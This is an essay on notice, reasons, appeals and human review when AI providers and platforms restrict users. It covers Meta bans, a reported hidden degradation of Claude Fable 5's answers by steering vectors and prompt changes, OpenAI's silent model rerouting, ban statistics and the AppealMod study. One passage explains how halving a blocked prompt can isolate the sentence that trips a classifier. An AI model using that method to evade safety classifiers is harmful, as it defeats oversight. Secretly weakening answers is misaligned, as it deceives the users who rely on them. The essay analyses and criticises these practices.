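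Automation can also make decisions more consistent. Two reviewers may disagree about the same post, whereas a classifier with fixed settings usually gives it the same result each time. This helps users who want to know what is allowed, but not those whose edge cases the classifier rejects every time.

Another advantage is privacy. In Mark's case, according to EFF, a digital rights group, Google employees looked through his entire collection of family and friends' photos as well as the one the AI had flagged. Anyone who appeals to Google today must agree to a review of their account data. A person who has told a chatbot about an illness or a client's legal trouble might reasonably prefer that no employee read the conversation. Automation also spares reviewers from repeatedly viewing graphic material, one of the tasks Meta wants to hand to AI.

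These reasons are strongest for the first decision, which a provider has to make about everyone, and weaker for appeals, because only some of the people it restricts will object. Someone who has lost an account may also gladly accept a delay of a few days and some loss of privacy to get it back. Appeals are still needed despite Meta's lower error rate, because a system that makes 13% fewer mistakes than people still makes 87 for every 100 of theirs.

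### When mistakes stand

The conclusion of the argument is that mistakes caused by missing facts stand. In practice, some of them stand until a journalist calls.

In June 2025, Instagram permanently disabled the business account of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, for child sexual exploitation after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. Instagram's mistake was missing that they were mother and child. SmarterArticles writes that she appealed within minutes and that Meta refused. Meta restored the account and apologised only after Australia's ABC News contacted it.

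Archer was one of many. More than 500 people complained to the BBC about bans that year, and the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that Meta often reversed bans when reporters raised them. Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook groups but denied any wider problem. One former teacher in London spent a month appealing against a ban for child sexual exploitation. The BBC understood that a human moderator had checked the case and upheld the ban, but Meta later restored the account and apologised. It banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case. Human involvement does not guarantee a correct decision, and how well human reviewers perform is a separate question.

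Hacked users have had the same difficulty. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts to hackers, and Meta then banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but Constantin reports that nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. Meta said its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper asked about, so these cases are not evidence against its newer AI. But they do show how little a user could achieve by giving Meta the information it lacked.

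Press cases cannot show how often this happens. Journalists choose the most striking ones, and people whose ordinary appeals succeed have little reason to call a newspaper. A reversal after a press inquiry doesn't prove that the ban was wrong, since a company may give in to avoid bad publicity. In several of these cases, though, the company admitted the mistake without learning anything the user could not have told it earlier, so the journalists helped mainly by getting someone at the company to look again.

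Some users could not have given even an attentive reviewer the relevant fact. A 21-year-old Texan whom the BBC calls Lucia lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks on the same child exploitation charge. She guessed the cause was a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops, because she thought they looked a little younger. If she was right, proof of their ages might have cleared her, but Meta never told her which post had broken the rules.

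## Notice and reasons: knowing that a restriction was applied

Lucia knew that Instagram had closed her account, but someone who gets a weak answer from a chatbot may not know that the provider restricted anything.

Notice means that the provider tells a user it has applied a restriction. Giving reasons means explaining which rule it applied, on what facts, and by what means, such as a classifier or a human reviewer. Without notice, a user doesn't know there is a decision to appeal, and will probably blame the model or their own instructions for the bad result. A user who is notified but given no reasons can appeal, but has to guess what the appeal should address.

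The table shows five levels of detail in the reasons a platform can give, using the case of the recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account after pasting in candidates' CVs. The recruiter says OpenAI gave only a category. The other rows are hypothetical.

| Reasons given | What the recruiter would learn | What an appeal could argue |
|---|---|---|
| None | The account is closed | Almost nothing specific |
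| Category | The ban is for "Cyber Abuse" | A general denial |
| Rule | The rule forbids breaking into other people's systems | Recruiting staff does not break this rule |
| Flagged material | The system flagged the CVs | The text is a candidate's work history |
| Evidence | Why OpenAI concluded that the user was planning an attack, and whether a person checked | The conclusion does not follow, or rests on a wrong fact |

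How much detail a user needs depends on why they were restricted. The owner of a hacked account would benefit most from evidence such as login times and places. A virologist whom Anthropic blocks on purpose needs to know only which rule was applied, because they can then tell that an appeal is pointless and that an expanded licence might help.

Developers often receive only a category as the reason for a restriction. When OpenAI cuts off a business customer's access over suspicious cybersecurity activity, the customer's software receives the error code "cyber_policy". For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, the same code can also mean that OpenAI blocked a single request. Those customers should probably keep their own copy of the request, since OpenAI may have no record to show them later.

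### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, users could see when its safeguards intervened over cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), but not when the safeguards intervened over the development of frontier (most advanced) AI models.

Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage, which the writer Jonathon Ready had highlighted. The restriction covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Fable would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective. The company listed three methods:

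- changing the prompt before the model processes it
- adding "steering vectors", which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- using a version of the model with a small amount of extra training

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces a longer extract in which the company also promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully". That promise is hard to reconcile with the measure's purpose. An engineer could have received plausible training code that Anthropic had deliberately made worse, then spent days looking for a mistake in their own work.

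Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical limits would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms. It was also concerned about speeding up companies that might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, but was unsure how severe this risk was.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic would still use its own best model for frontier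 research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, mocked a model that would become "a bit dumb" when someone needed AI for Alzheimer's research.

Only some of this criticism concerned secrecy. Howard's objection, for example, applies equally to a restriction users can see. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Mowshowitz thought the company had legitimate reasons to keep competitors from using Fable this way, but considered hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

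On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and stopped keeping the restriction secret, but left it in place. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers who connected to the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to reflect these changes.

People who use a developer's product still learn of the restriction only if the developer tells them. The category that developers receive also does not fully explain the restriction. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic also justified the restriction by saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips and erode the lead of the US and its allies. A user whose refusal mentions only competing AI models cannot tell whether Anthropic regards their work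 as a commercial, safety or national security problem.

The original system card made the policy public, so critics could contest it, and they quickly did. But it did not notify the people affected, so engineers could not tell from it whether Anthropic had weakened a particular answer. It also gave everyone else in the field a reason to distrust poor answers, even though Anthropic estimated that the limits affected only 0.03% of traffic.

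### Visibility against precision

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic defended its original choice to use hidden safeguards. The company said that visible safeguards take time to develop because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly "with very few false positives".

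Someone probing a safeguard can reword a request until the notice disappears, learning from each attempt whether the classifier blocks that wording. The provider can widen the classifier to cover the disguised requests, but it will then also catch more harmless requests that resemble them. If the safeguard is hidden, the person has to judge from the quality of each answer whether the safeguard was triggered, which is slower and less certain.

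Notice conflicts with precision. Suppose a hidden classifier flags 300 requests in a million, which matches Anthropic's 0.03%, and 270 of them concern frontier AI development. A visible classifier broad enough to withstand probing might flag 900, 290 of them correctly. Wrong flags would rise from 30 to 610. All these numbers except the 300 are invented.

The two kinds of wrong flag do different amounts of harm, though. With the visible classifier, the user sees a notice, gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and can complain. With the hidden one, the user gets a deliberately weakened answer and may rely on it. If we ignore the 20 extra requests that the visible classifier catches, it does less harm overall only if a hidden mistake is more than about 20 times as bad as a visible one. That is plausible if the hidden mistake ruins a week-long training run, but less so if it makes a few lines of code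 slightly slower.

Anthropic told Goldman that making the restriction visible might mean more false positives for users while it refined the classifiers. In the revised system card, it acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. It does not appear to have published how many more harmless requests the visible version caught.

The claim that the hidden version had very few false positives is also difficult to check. Anthropic could test the classifier on sample requests, but it would get few useful complaints because users could not know that they had encountered a false positive. Hiding the safeguard could therefore have made it harder to keep the classifier precise.

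Secrecy might also have been least effective against the people Anthropic most wanted to stop. A rival AI company that had read the system card would know to look for weakened answers, and probably employs people who could measure them. A graduate student with a harmless question would have much more trouble detecting them.

A visible safeguard does not have to stay broad. Anthropic could have launched Fable with a broad visible classifier and narrowed it later, as it did for biology, or it could have delayed the launch, so hiding the limits mainly saved it time.

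### OpenAI's rerouted programmers

OpenAI had left some users similarly uninformed when it began rerouting cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 in February 2026. It had apparently not finished building the notices.

In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI had announced an access programme for security work. According to an extract that a commenter copied into a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, OpenAI warned in the announcement that developers doing such work "may be impacted" while it adjusted its classifiers. A programmer could not have learned from that warning that a different model might answer, or that one just had.

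At first, only an early test version of Codex's command-line tool showed a message when OpenAI rerouted a request. OpenAI said the other versions would do so within days. The company also invited users to report mistakes with a feedback command, but users who had not noticed the switch had little reason to use it.

One subscriber found signs of a model switch in the software's logs. In the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the user describes a session on 12 February that suddenly became much slower and felt very different. The user turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the record of a response. In a later comment, the user writes that the problem had returned despite an identity check with OpenAI.

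Codex users could discover the restriction from these logs, but similar logs would probably not have helped Fable users. OpenAI had substituted a different model, so the logs showed the substitute's name. Anthropic planned to weaken Fable itself, so a log would presumably still have shown Fable's name.

Even with a notice, Codex users might have struggled to learn what had triggered the rerouting. OpenAI was checking whole accounts and planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Under an account-level check, someone who analysed malware on Monday might get the weaker model for ordinary programming on Tuesday. A notice that OpenAI had rerouted Tuesday's request would be accurate, but would not identify Monday's work as the trigger.

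A software bug apparently made matters worse. According to a second-hand account from a commenter in usefulposter's thread, the bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users for cyber abuse by mistake, OpenAI seemed to have fixed it, and most people did not need to do anything. OpenAI's page on the safeguards does not mention the bug. It says the company expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and that they might occasionally flag legitimate work, but it gives no number of accounts. The number of people the bug affected is therefore unknown, and some of them may never have found out.

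OpenAI planned to add notices to every version of Codex, with a link to its access programme, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. The user who quoted it complained that "false triggers" were locking people out. The link is useful to a security professional, but a notice that offers a remedy without giving a reason can send other users to the wrong remedy. Someone affected by the bug might have gone through an identity check to fix OpenAI's mistake.

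### A ban on seventy colleagues

Organisations and individuals need different information about a restriction. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* (alpinisme), an employee of an agricultural technology company describes how about 70 colleagues woke up one Monday in April 2026 to emails suspending their Claude accounts. Each email linked to a form for a personal appeal. The employee first suspected phishing, then assumed that the ban was individual and tried to remember what they had done wrong. Colleagues realised that Anthropic had banned the whole organisation only when they compared notes on Slack.

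The company's administrators had received no warning either. The employee could only guess whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the restriction. A day and a half after submitting the form, the company had heard nothing. This is one employee's unverified account, without a response from Anthropic.

The company paid separately for an account that connected its own software to Claude, and this account kept working after the ban. Anthropic then sent a renewal bill for it, but the administrators could not check the usage or the bill because Anthropic had banned the email addresses they used to log in.

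A better notice would have gone to the administrators first and told them that the whole organisation was affected. It would have identified the rule and the conduct, and whether Anthropic suspected one member or the company itself. If one person was the cause, the administrators could have investigated, removed that person's access and asked Anthropic to restore everyone else's. The notice would also have listed the products that still worked and were still being charged for, and the administrators would have remained able to manage them.

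The other employees need a shorter message saying that their employer's account is on hold, that this does not mean they did anything wrong, and that an administrator is handling the appeal. One appeal with a case number would also be easier for Anthropic to review than 70 forms from people who do not know what they are appealing. Details of a suspected employee's conversations should go only to the people who need them, since a wrong accusation could damage the employee's career.

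### Reasons that help evaders

The same details that help an innocent user appeal can help a guilty one avoid detection. If a provider quotes the sentence that triggered a block, an attacker can rewrite it.

For a single blocked request, though, notice alone may reveal most of this. Suppose a prompt has 128 sentences and one of them triggers the classifier. The attacker submits half the prompt. If the provider blocks it, the sentence is in that half; otherwise it is in the other. Halving the remaining text each time isolates the sentence in seven attempts, because 2⁷ = 128. A provider that quoted the sentence would save the attacker those seven attempts. The method does not work if the classifier responds to the purpose of the whole conversation, and a provider can also detect someone who keeps submitting fragments of a blocked prompt.

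Explaining a decision helps an attacker more when the penalty is a ban, because the attacker loses an account with each failed attempt. For example, if a provider explains that it linked several fraudulent accounts through a shared payment card, the fraudster will use different cards next time.

Providers can deal with this by telling every banned user which rule they applied and which messages they flagged, while withholding how they detected those messages. The user normally wrote the messages and already has a copy, so this reveals little about the provider's methods. That much detail would have been enough for the recruiter and probably for Lucia. Users who lose an account have a stronger claim to it than users who are refused one answer. European law already requires some online services to give reasons for their restrictions.

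A provider can also delay giving its reasons. If it is investigating a network of fake accounts, it might wait until it has closed all of them before explaining how it connected them. But delay harms a company whose staff cannot work, and reasons that arrive after OpenAI's seven-day cybersecurity restriction has ended are too late to shorten it. A fixed deadline would at least stop a provider from withholding its reasons indefinitely once the need for secrecy has passed.

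If evidence is too sensitive to share with the user even later, the provider could show it to a reviewer instead. A reviewer with the full file might notice that a flagged message was part of a CV, or that two unrelated people had used the same office internet connection. But the reviewer may lack facts that only the user knows. Mark, the father who had photographed his son for a doctor, might have been able to explain the video that Google later cited to defend its ban, but to do so in an appeal, he would have needed to know that the video counted against him. Google could have told him that without revealing how its software detects abuse.

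## Appeals: being heard, and what the figures show

A user who knows why a provider restricted them still needs a way to respond. An appeal asks the provider to reconsider a decision, and is easy to confuse with a complaint, a support ticket or product feedback. Suppose the recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account over candidates' CVs sends OpenAI four emails. The first explains that the flagged text came from job applications and asks for the account back, which is an appeal. The second objects to the curt wording of the ban notice. This is a complaint, and OpenAI could apologise for the wording without lifting the ban. The third reports that an appeal link doesn't open, which is a support ticket. The fourth suggests that OpenAI train its classifier to recognise CVs. This is product feedback, which might protect other recruiters from similar bans but would not reopen this account.

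Companies and lawmakers do not use these words consistently. OpenAI accepts appeals through its support desk, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, uses "complaint" for what most companies call an appeal. Whatever the form is called, users should state plainly which decision they want the company to reverse.

An appeal is useful mainly because it lets the user add something, and a second decision on the same material achieves little. The owner of a hacked account can add the fact that they were on a plane when someone else logged in, and the recruiter can argue that summarising a CV is not hacking. For *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) interviewed volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit, who said that talking to banned users sometimes revealed a mistake. One described a moderator who "simply did not get the joke".

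AI providers allow such additions but promise little in response. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may reassess, considering any additional information you provide". One version of Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the help page that links to its appeal form, warned of slow replies due to a recent launch and a rise in email.

### Meta's appeals without explanations

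In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that Meta did not let users in the EU effectively challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules* reports that the appeal systems on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain themselves or supply evidence. The Commission had worked with the Irish media regulator, which passed on 97 complaints from members of the public about possible breaches of the law.

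Meta disagreed. It said it had changed its appeals process since the law took effect and was confident that its changes "match what is required under the law in the EU". A final finding could have brought a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide annual turnover, as well as periodic penalty payments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

The Commission never made that final finding. On 30 November 2026 it accepted commitments from Meta and made them legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out, so users may have to wait until the end of March 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta will add a text box for explanations and let users attach up to three files.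 The Commission also closed this part of its investigation. It said this did not mean it had found Meta compliant, and that it could open new proceedings, according to Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026).

Three files would be enough to contest many of the mistakes described earlier. Madison Archer, the beautician whom Instagram banned over a video with her daughter, could have attached a birth certificate. But she lives in Australia, and the commitments cover only users in the EU.

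It is less clear what will happen to the files. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship and has documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year. She told Ströbele Romero that Meta should explain who examines the evidence and how much of that work it automates. She also wants the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

A text box may not make users feel fairly treated either. Atreja and colleagues describe an earlier online experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and others comparing appeal designs. Participants who had space to explain themselves used it to defend their behaviour, add context and question the rules, but no design seemed fairer to participants than another. The extra space may have made so little difference because the scenarios were hypothetical and nothing participants wrote could change the unfavourable outcome.

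### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its rounded figures. The overturn rate is the number of overturned bans divided by the number of appeals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
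| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The latest figures, from Anthropic (2026), differ sharply from the rest. Bans and appeals both rose about eightfold in six months, but overturned bans rose about 25-fold. If Anthropic had kept reversing 3.3% of appealed bans, it would have restored about 13,000 accounts instead of 42,000. It does not explain the difference alongside the figures.

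The rise could have come from a wave of mistaken bans, more careful or more lenient reviewers, or a shift towards bans that are easier to disprove, such as those based on a user's location.

Anthropic widened its description of the grounds for bans. Its figures for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) named only violations of the usage policy. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. But the overturn rate for that period was still 3.3%, so the new wording does not by itself explain the jump. Anthropic may have started using the added grounds much more heavily in 2026, but outsiders cannot check this because the totals are not broken down by ground.

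Timing could distort the rate too. If Anthropic received many appeals in June and decided them in July, those appeals may count in the first half of the year and the resulting reversals in the second. With appeals rising this fast, the share of appeals that eventually succeed could be higher than 10.6%.

Duplicate appeals also affect the figures, because a user may appeal twice. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, counts duplicates separately. Of the 8,288 user appeals it reported, it approved 42%, rejected 48% and classed 10% as duplicates. Without the duplicates, the approval rate would be 47%. Anthropic does not say whether its 398,000 appeals include duplicates.

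### Comparing the figures with other companies'

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users have appealed since the Digital Services Act took effect. That is almost three times Anthropic's latest rate.

The two figures cover different kinds of decisions, so the gap does not show that Anthropic's reviewers are three times as strict or its bans three times as accurate. The European figure combines account suspensions with decisions about individual posts, including those that a platform deleted or made harder to find. Wrongly restoring one post is a small risk, but an AI provider that restores a fraudster's account may be returning a tool the fraudster will use every day, so it has reason to demand stronger evidence. The people appealing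 probably differ too. Many of Anthropic's millions of banned accounts may have belonged to people who open them in bulk, while the European figure includes a large number of ordinary users unhappy with a decision about a single post.

Reversal rates also vary widely among platforms in Europe. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a post on a personal blog, Maynard used the platforms' own reports to calculate that they reversed 39% of the 45.3 million appeals with a disclosed outcome in the second half of 2025. The online retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5%, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. An average across such different businesses depends heavily on which of them receive the most appeals. Anthropic's 10.6% is close to YouTube's rate and well below 30%, but neither comparison is good evidence of how well Anthropic reviews appeals.

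The reversal rate covers only decisions that someone appealed, so Maynard goes too far in describing it as the nearest thing to a "self-graded error rate" available under the law. The underlying reports are also uneven. Trujillo and colleagues checked those of eight large social media platforms for the same six months and found problems with every one. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

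Another AI provider would make a better comparison, but little comparable data is available. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation and 620 government requests for account data other than content, but gives no total for bans or appeals. OpenAI files data on EU user complaints in standard spreadsheets. However, its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings as suspensions and can count several actions against a single piece of content. Treating every recorded suspension as a lost account would therefore overstate the number of people OpenAI locked out.

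Anthropic has filed an EU report too, but it covers only some features of Claude.ai. Google's entries in Maynard's table cover Search, Shopping and YouTube, but not its chatbot Gemini. Google Search alone received 17.8 million complaints, and Google did not disclose the outcome of any of them. Anthropic therefore deserves some credit for publishing worldwide totals that its critics can use against it.

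### What an overturn rate can reveal

In October 2026, 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, concluded from the 10.5% success rate that appeals to Anthropic were practically for show. It added that the company would rather wrongly ban ten thousand people than let one offender through. The figures support neither conclusion, because they are equally compatible with a company that makes few mistakes.

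Consider two imaginary providers that publish identical figures: 100,000 bans, 3,500 appeals and 350 overturned bans.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bans | 700 | 17,500 |
| Appeals from wrongly banned users | 350 | 1,750 |
| Appeals from rightly banned users | 3,150 | 1,750 |
| Wrong bans reversed on appeal | 350 | 350 |
| Wrong bans left in place | 350 | 17,150 |
| Overturn rate | 10% | 10% |

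Provider A rarely bans the wrong person, and its reviewers correct every mistake that reaches them. Provider B bans 25 times as many people wrongly, and its reviewers miss four out of five of the mistakes they see. If reviewers never restore an account that deserved its ban, the arithmetic is simple. Let *w* be the share of appeals that come from wrongly banned users, and *r* the share of those that reviewers grant:

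overturn rate = *w* × *r*

Suppose 10% of appeals to Provider A come from innocent people and reviewers grant all of those, while 50% of appeals to Provider B come from innocent people and reviewers grant 20% of those. If reviewers reject all other appeals, both providers report a 10% success rate. A low rate can therefore mean that few innocent people appealed or that reviewers paid little attention, and readers cannot tell which from the published totals.

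We can learn even less from the totals about people who never appealed. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received no appeal for about 11 million bans. Some of those users were presumably spammers who opened another account. Others may have missed the email, struggled to write in a foreign language or assumed that nobody would read their appeal. Someone who had used a free account only twice might not have bothered. The lack of an appeal therefore doesn't show that a user was guilty, and an appeal is weak evidence of innocence when it takes only a few minutes.

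Any estimate of how many of the 11.4 million bans were wrong depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the majority that users did not appeal. If all of those were right, about 42,000 bans were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the bans that users appealed, the total is about 1.2 million. Both estimates also assume that Anthropic's reviewers decided every appeal correctly.

A reversal does not always mean that the ban was a mistake, either. The Reddit moderators whom Atreja and colleagues interviewed were more willing to lift a ban if the user apologised or showed that they now understood the rules. In those cases, the original ban might have been correct. If Anthropic also gives second chances, even 42,000 could overstate the number of errors it has admitted.

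The rate is most useful for spotting changes within one company. A jump from 3.3% to 10.6% is a good reason to ask Anthropic what happened. Separate rates for each ground for a ban would help identify the cause. For instance, if Anthropic reversed 40% of appealed location bans and 1% of appealed fraud bans, its location checks would be the obvious thing to investigate.

To find out how often its bans are wrong, a provider would have to re-examine a random sample of all its bans, including those nobody appealed. Reviewers should not know what the company decided or whether the user objected. The provider could mix in similar accounts that it had left open, so that reviewers could not assume every account had been banned.

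If about 5% of bans are wrong, a random sample of roughly 1,800 bans would usually give an estimate within one percentage point of the true figure. That is less than half a percent of the number of appeals Anthropic received in six months. Anthropic would probably need separate samples for paying customers and for each ground for a ban, since spam accounts could otherwise make up most of the sample. A similar check on rejected appeals would show how often reviewers miss a mistake.

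Even a blind review could miss an error if the deciding fact was never in the file. Reviewers would have to ask the users in the sample for their side, and some would not reply. Still, providers could build on checks they already run. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that human raters periodically checked its automated systems for accuracy, and that human agents reviewed appeals against account terminations. It did not publish an error rate for those terminations.

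### A longer form on Reddit

Appeals take less effort to write than to review. The Reddit moderators complained that a banned user could send a single sentence and leave them to search through years of posts. Atreja and colleagues built a system called AppealMod to shift some of this work to the user, and tested it for four months in 2022 on r/pics, a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members.

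The researchers randomly divided 880 people who appealed against permanent bans into two groups. The control group used Reddit's normal process, in which the first message went straight to the moderators. In the other group, a bot replied with a link to a form and hid the appeal until the user had completed the form. Users had to identify the rule they had broken, explain what led to their behaviour and describe how they might act differently in future. They also had to say which of five sample comments the community would allow. Those who finished typically took just under five minutes. Human moderators made every final decision.

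| | Normal process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of appeals submitted | 11% | 10% |
| Granted, as a share of appeals seen | 11% | 32% |

The form cut the moderators' queue by 70%, yet they lifted almost as many bans as without it. It also filtered out most abuse. An automated tool rated 57 of the first messages in the form group as toxic, and only five of their senders completed the form. Moderators told the researchers that the answers gave them context they could not easily get elsewhere.

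The last row of the table shows another way overturn rates can mislead. Among the appeals that moderators saw, the success rate nearly tripled, even though random assignment should have made the bans in the two groups about equally sound. An AI provider could raise its own rate the same way, by making its appeal form longer and counting only completed appeals.

Atreja and colleagues conclude that the people who gave up were mostly insincere or abusive, and they have some evidence for this. Using 6,543 earlier appeals, they trained a model to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. Users with better predicted chances were more likely to finish the form. But the model learned from moderators' past decisions, and the people whose messages moderators liked were not necessarily the people who deserved to return. Of the 311 people who gave up, 259 had written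 nothing that the tool classed as toxic. The researchers acknowledge that the English-only form may have put off people with a different first language.

The difference between 48 and 42 successful appeals could easily be chance, but the experiment was also too small to rule out that the form reduced the success rate. Its results are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 40% lower with the form to nearly 30% higher.

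The share of people appealing who got an answer from a moderator fell from 60% under the normal process to 24% with the form. Moderators answered 80% of the appeals that reached them through the form, up from 60% under the normal process, which the researchers count as an improvement.

AI providers could still learn from the form. Five minutes is not long for someone who has lost years of work, and specific questions help people who don't know what a reviewer needs. But the questions on r/pics suited people who had broken a rule and wanted forgiveness. An innocent user who has to explain how they will behave better next time may reasonably give up. A provider that bans people by mistake would need to ask instead whether anyone else had access to the account, where the user lives, or who authorised a security test, for example.

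Such a form also depends on the user knowing the reason for the ban. In a three-week pilot before the experiment, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form wrote that they did not know why the moderators had banned them, even where the ban message gave a reason. The researchers then asked users to copy the reason into the form and exempted anyone whose message had not included one. Many people banned from Claude or ChatGPT were given little explanation that they could have copied into such a form.

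A form could save a provider substantial reviewing time. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals Anthropic received in the first half of 2026, the work would occupy about 75 people full time for those six months. If a form deterred the same share of users as it did on Reddit, fewer than 25 people could do the work, or the same 75 could spend over half an hour on each appeal.

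## Human review: when it is more than a formality

A company can truthfully claim human review whether its reviewer spends ten seconds on an appeal or half an hour. A human moderator reportedly upheld Instagram's ban on the London teacher, and Meta later apologised for the ban. Users therefore need to know what the person reviewing their case was able to do.

### Four conditions

TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves a system's decisions, as opposed to a formality or a symbolic gesture. That is a sensible goal, but it takes many cases to find out whether decisions have improved. For a single appeal, it is easier to ask whether the reviewer was in a position to notice an error. This requires:

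- access to the evidence behind the decision and to the user's reply
- authority to reverse the decision
- enough time to examine the case
- a judgement that is not anchored on the machine's verdict, meaning that the reviewer does not start from the machine's answer and look for reasons to keep it

Governments have been vaguer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee algorithms. Only seven called for "meaningful" oversight, and none of those defined it precisely. They broadly agreed that the person should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. Understanding the algorithm matters less in an appeal, because a reviewer can recognise a job applicant's CV without knowing how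 a classifier mistook it for a hacking plan.

Five seconds may be long enough for a reviewer to reject an appeal that consists of one insult from an account that sent 4,000 identical phishing messages. But a 200-word explanation takes 50 seconds to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute, so a reviewer who rejects it after five seconds can't have considered the user's side.

Another reviewer has ten minutes and full authority, but sees only a risk score of 0.97 out of 1. This reviewer can decide that 0.97 is too low to justify a ban, which software could do faster, but could not discover that the score is wrong even with more time.

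A second AI that reads the whole file, confirms the security tester's contract with the hospital and can restore the account might meet all four conditions better than a tired employee would. A company that called this human review would mislead its users, but the AI might correct as many mistakes as a human reviewer would.

Such a system is most likely to fail the fourth condition. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) investigates whether language models that check software for security flaws rely too heavily on another tool's assurances. In an appeal, the second model could similarly treat the first one's flag as evidence of guilt. It could also share the first model's mistakes. If its errors were random, it might uphold one wrongful ban in ten, but if both models had learned to associate the phrase "exploit development" with crime, it might uphold every wrongful ban on recruiters who used the phrase.

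### Uber's two reviewers

In a case involving four Uber drivers, Dutch courts considered how much human involvement is enough. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and they argued that it had done so solely by automated means, which European data protection law restricts. Uber replied that its software only detected possible fraud and that members of a specialised team then investigated. According to the law firm De Clercq, two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 a lower court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention".

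The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023 in the case of three of the drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side, and Uber's messages to them had not described any specific conduct. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) quotes the court's conclusion that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

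The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible.

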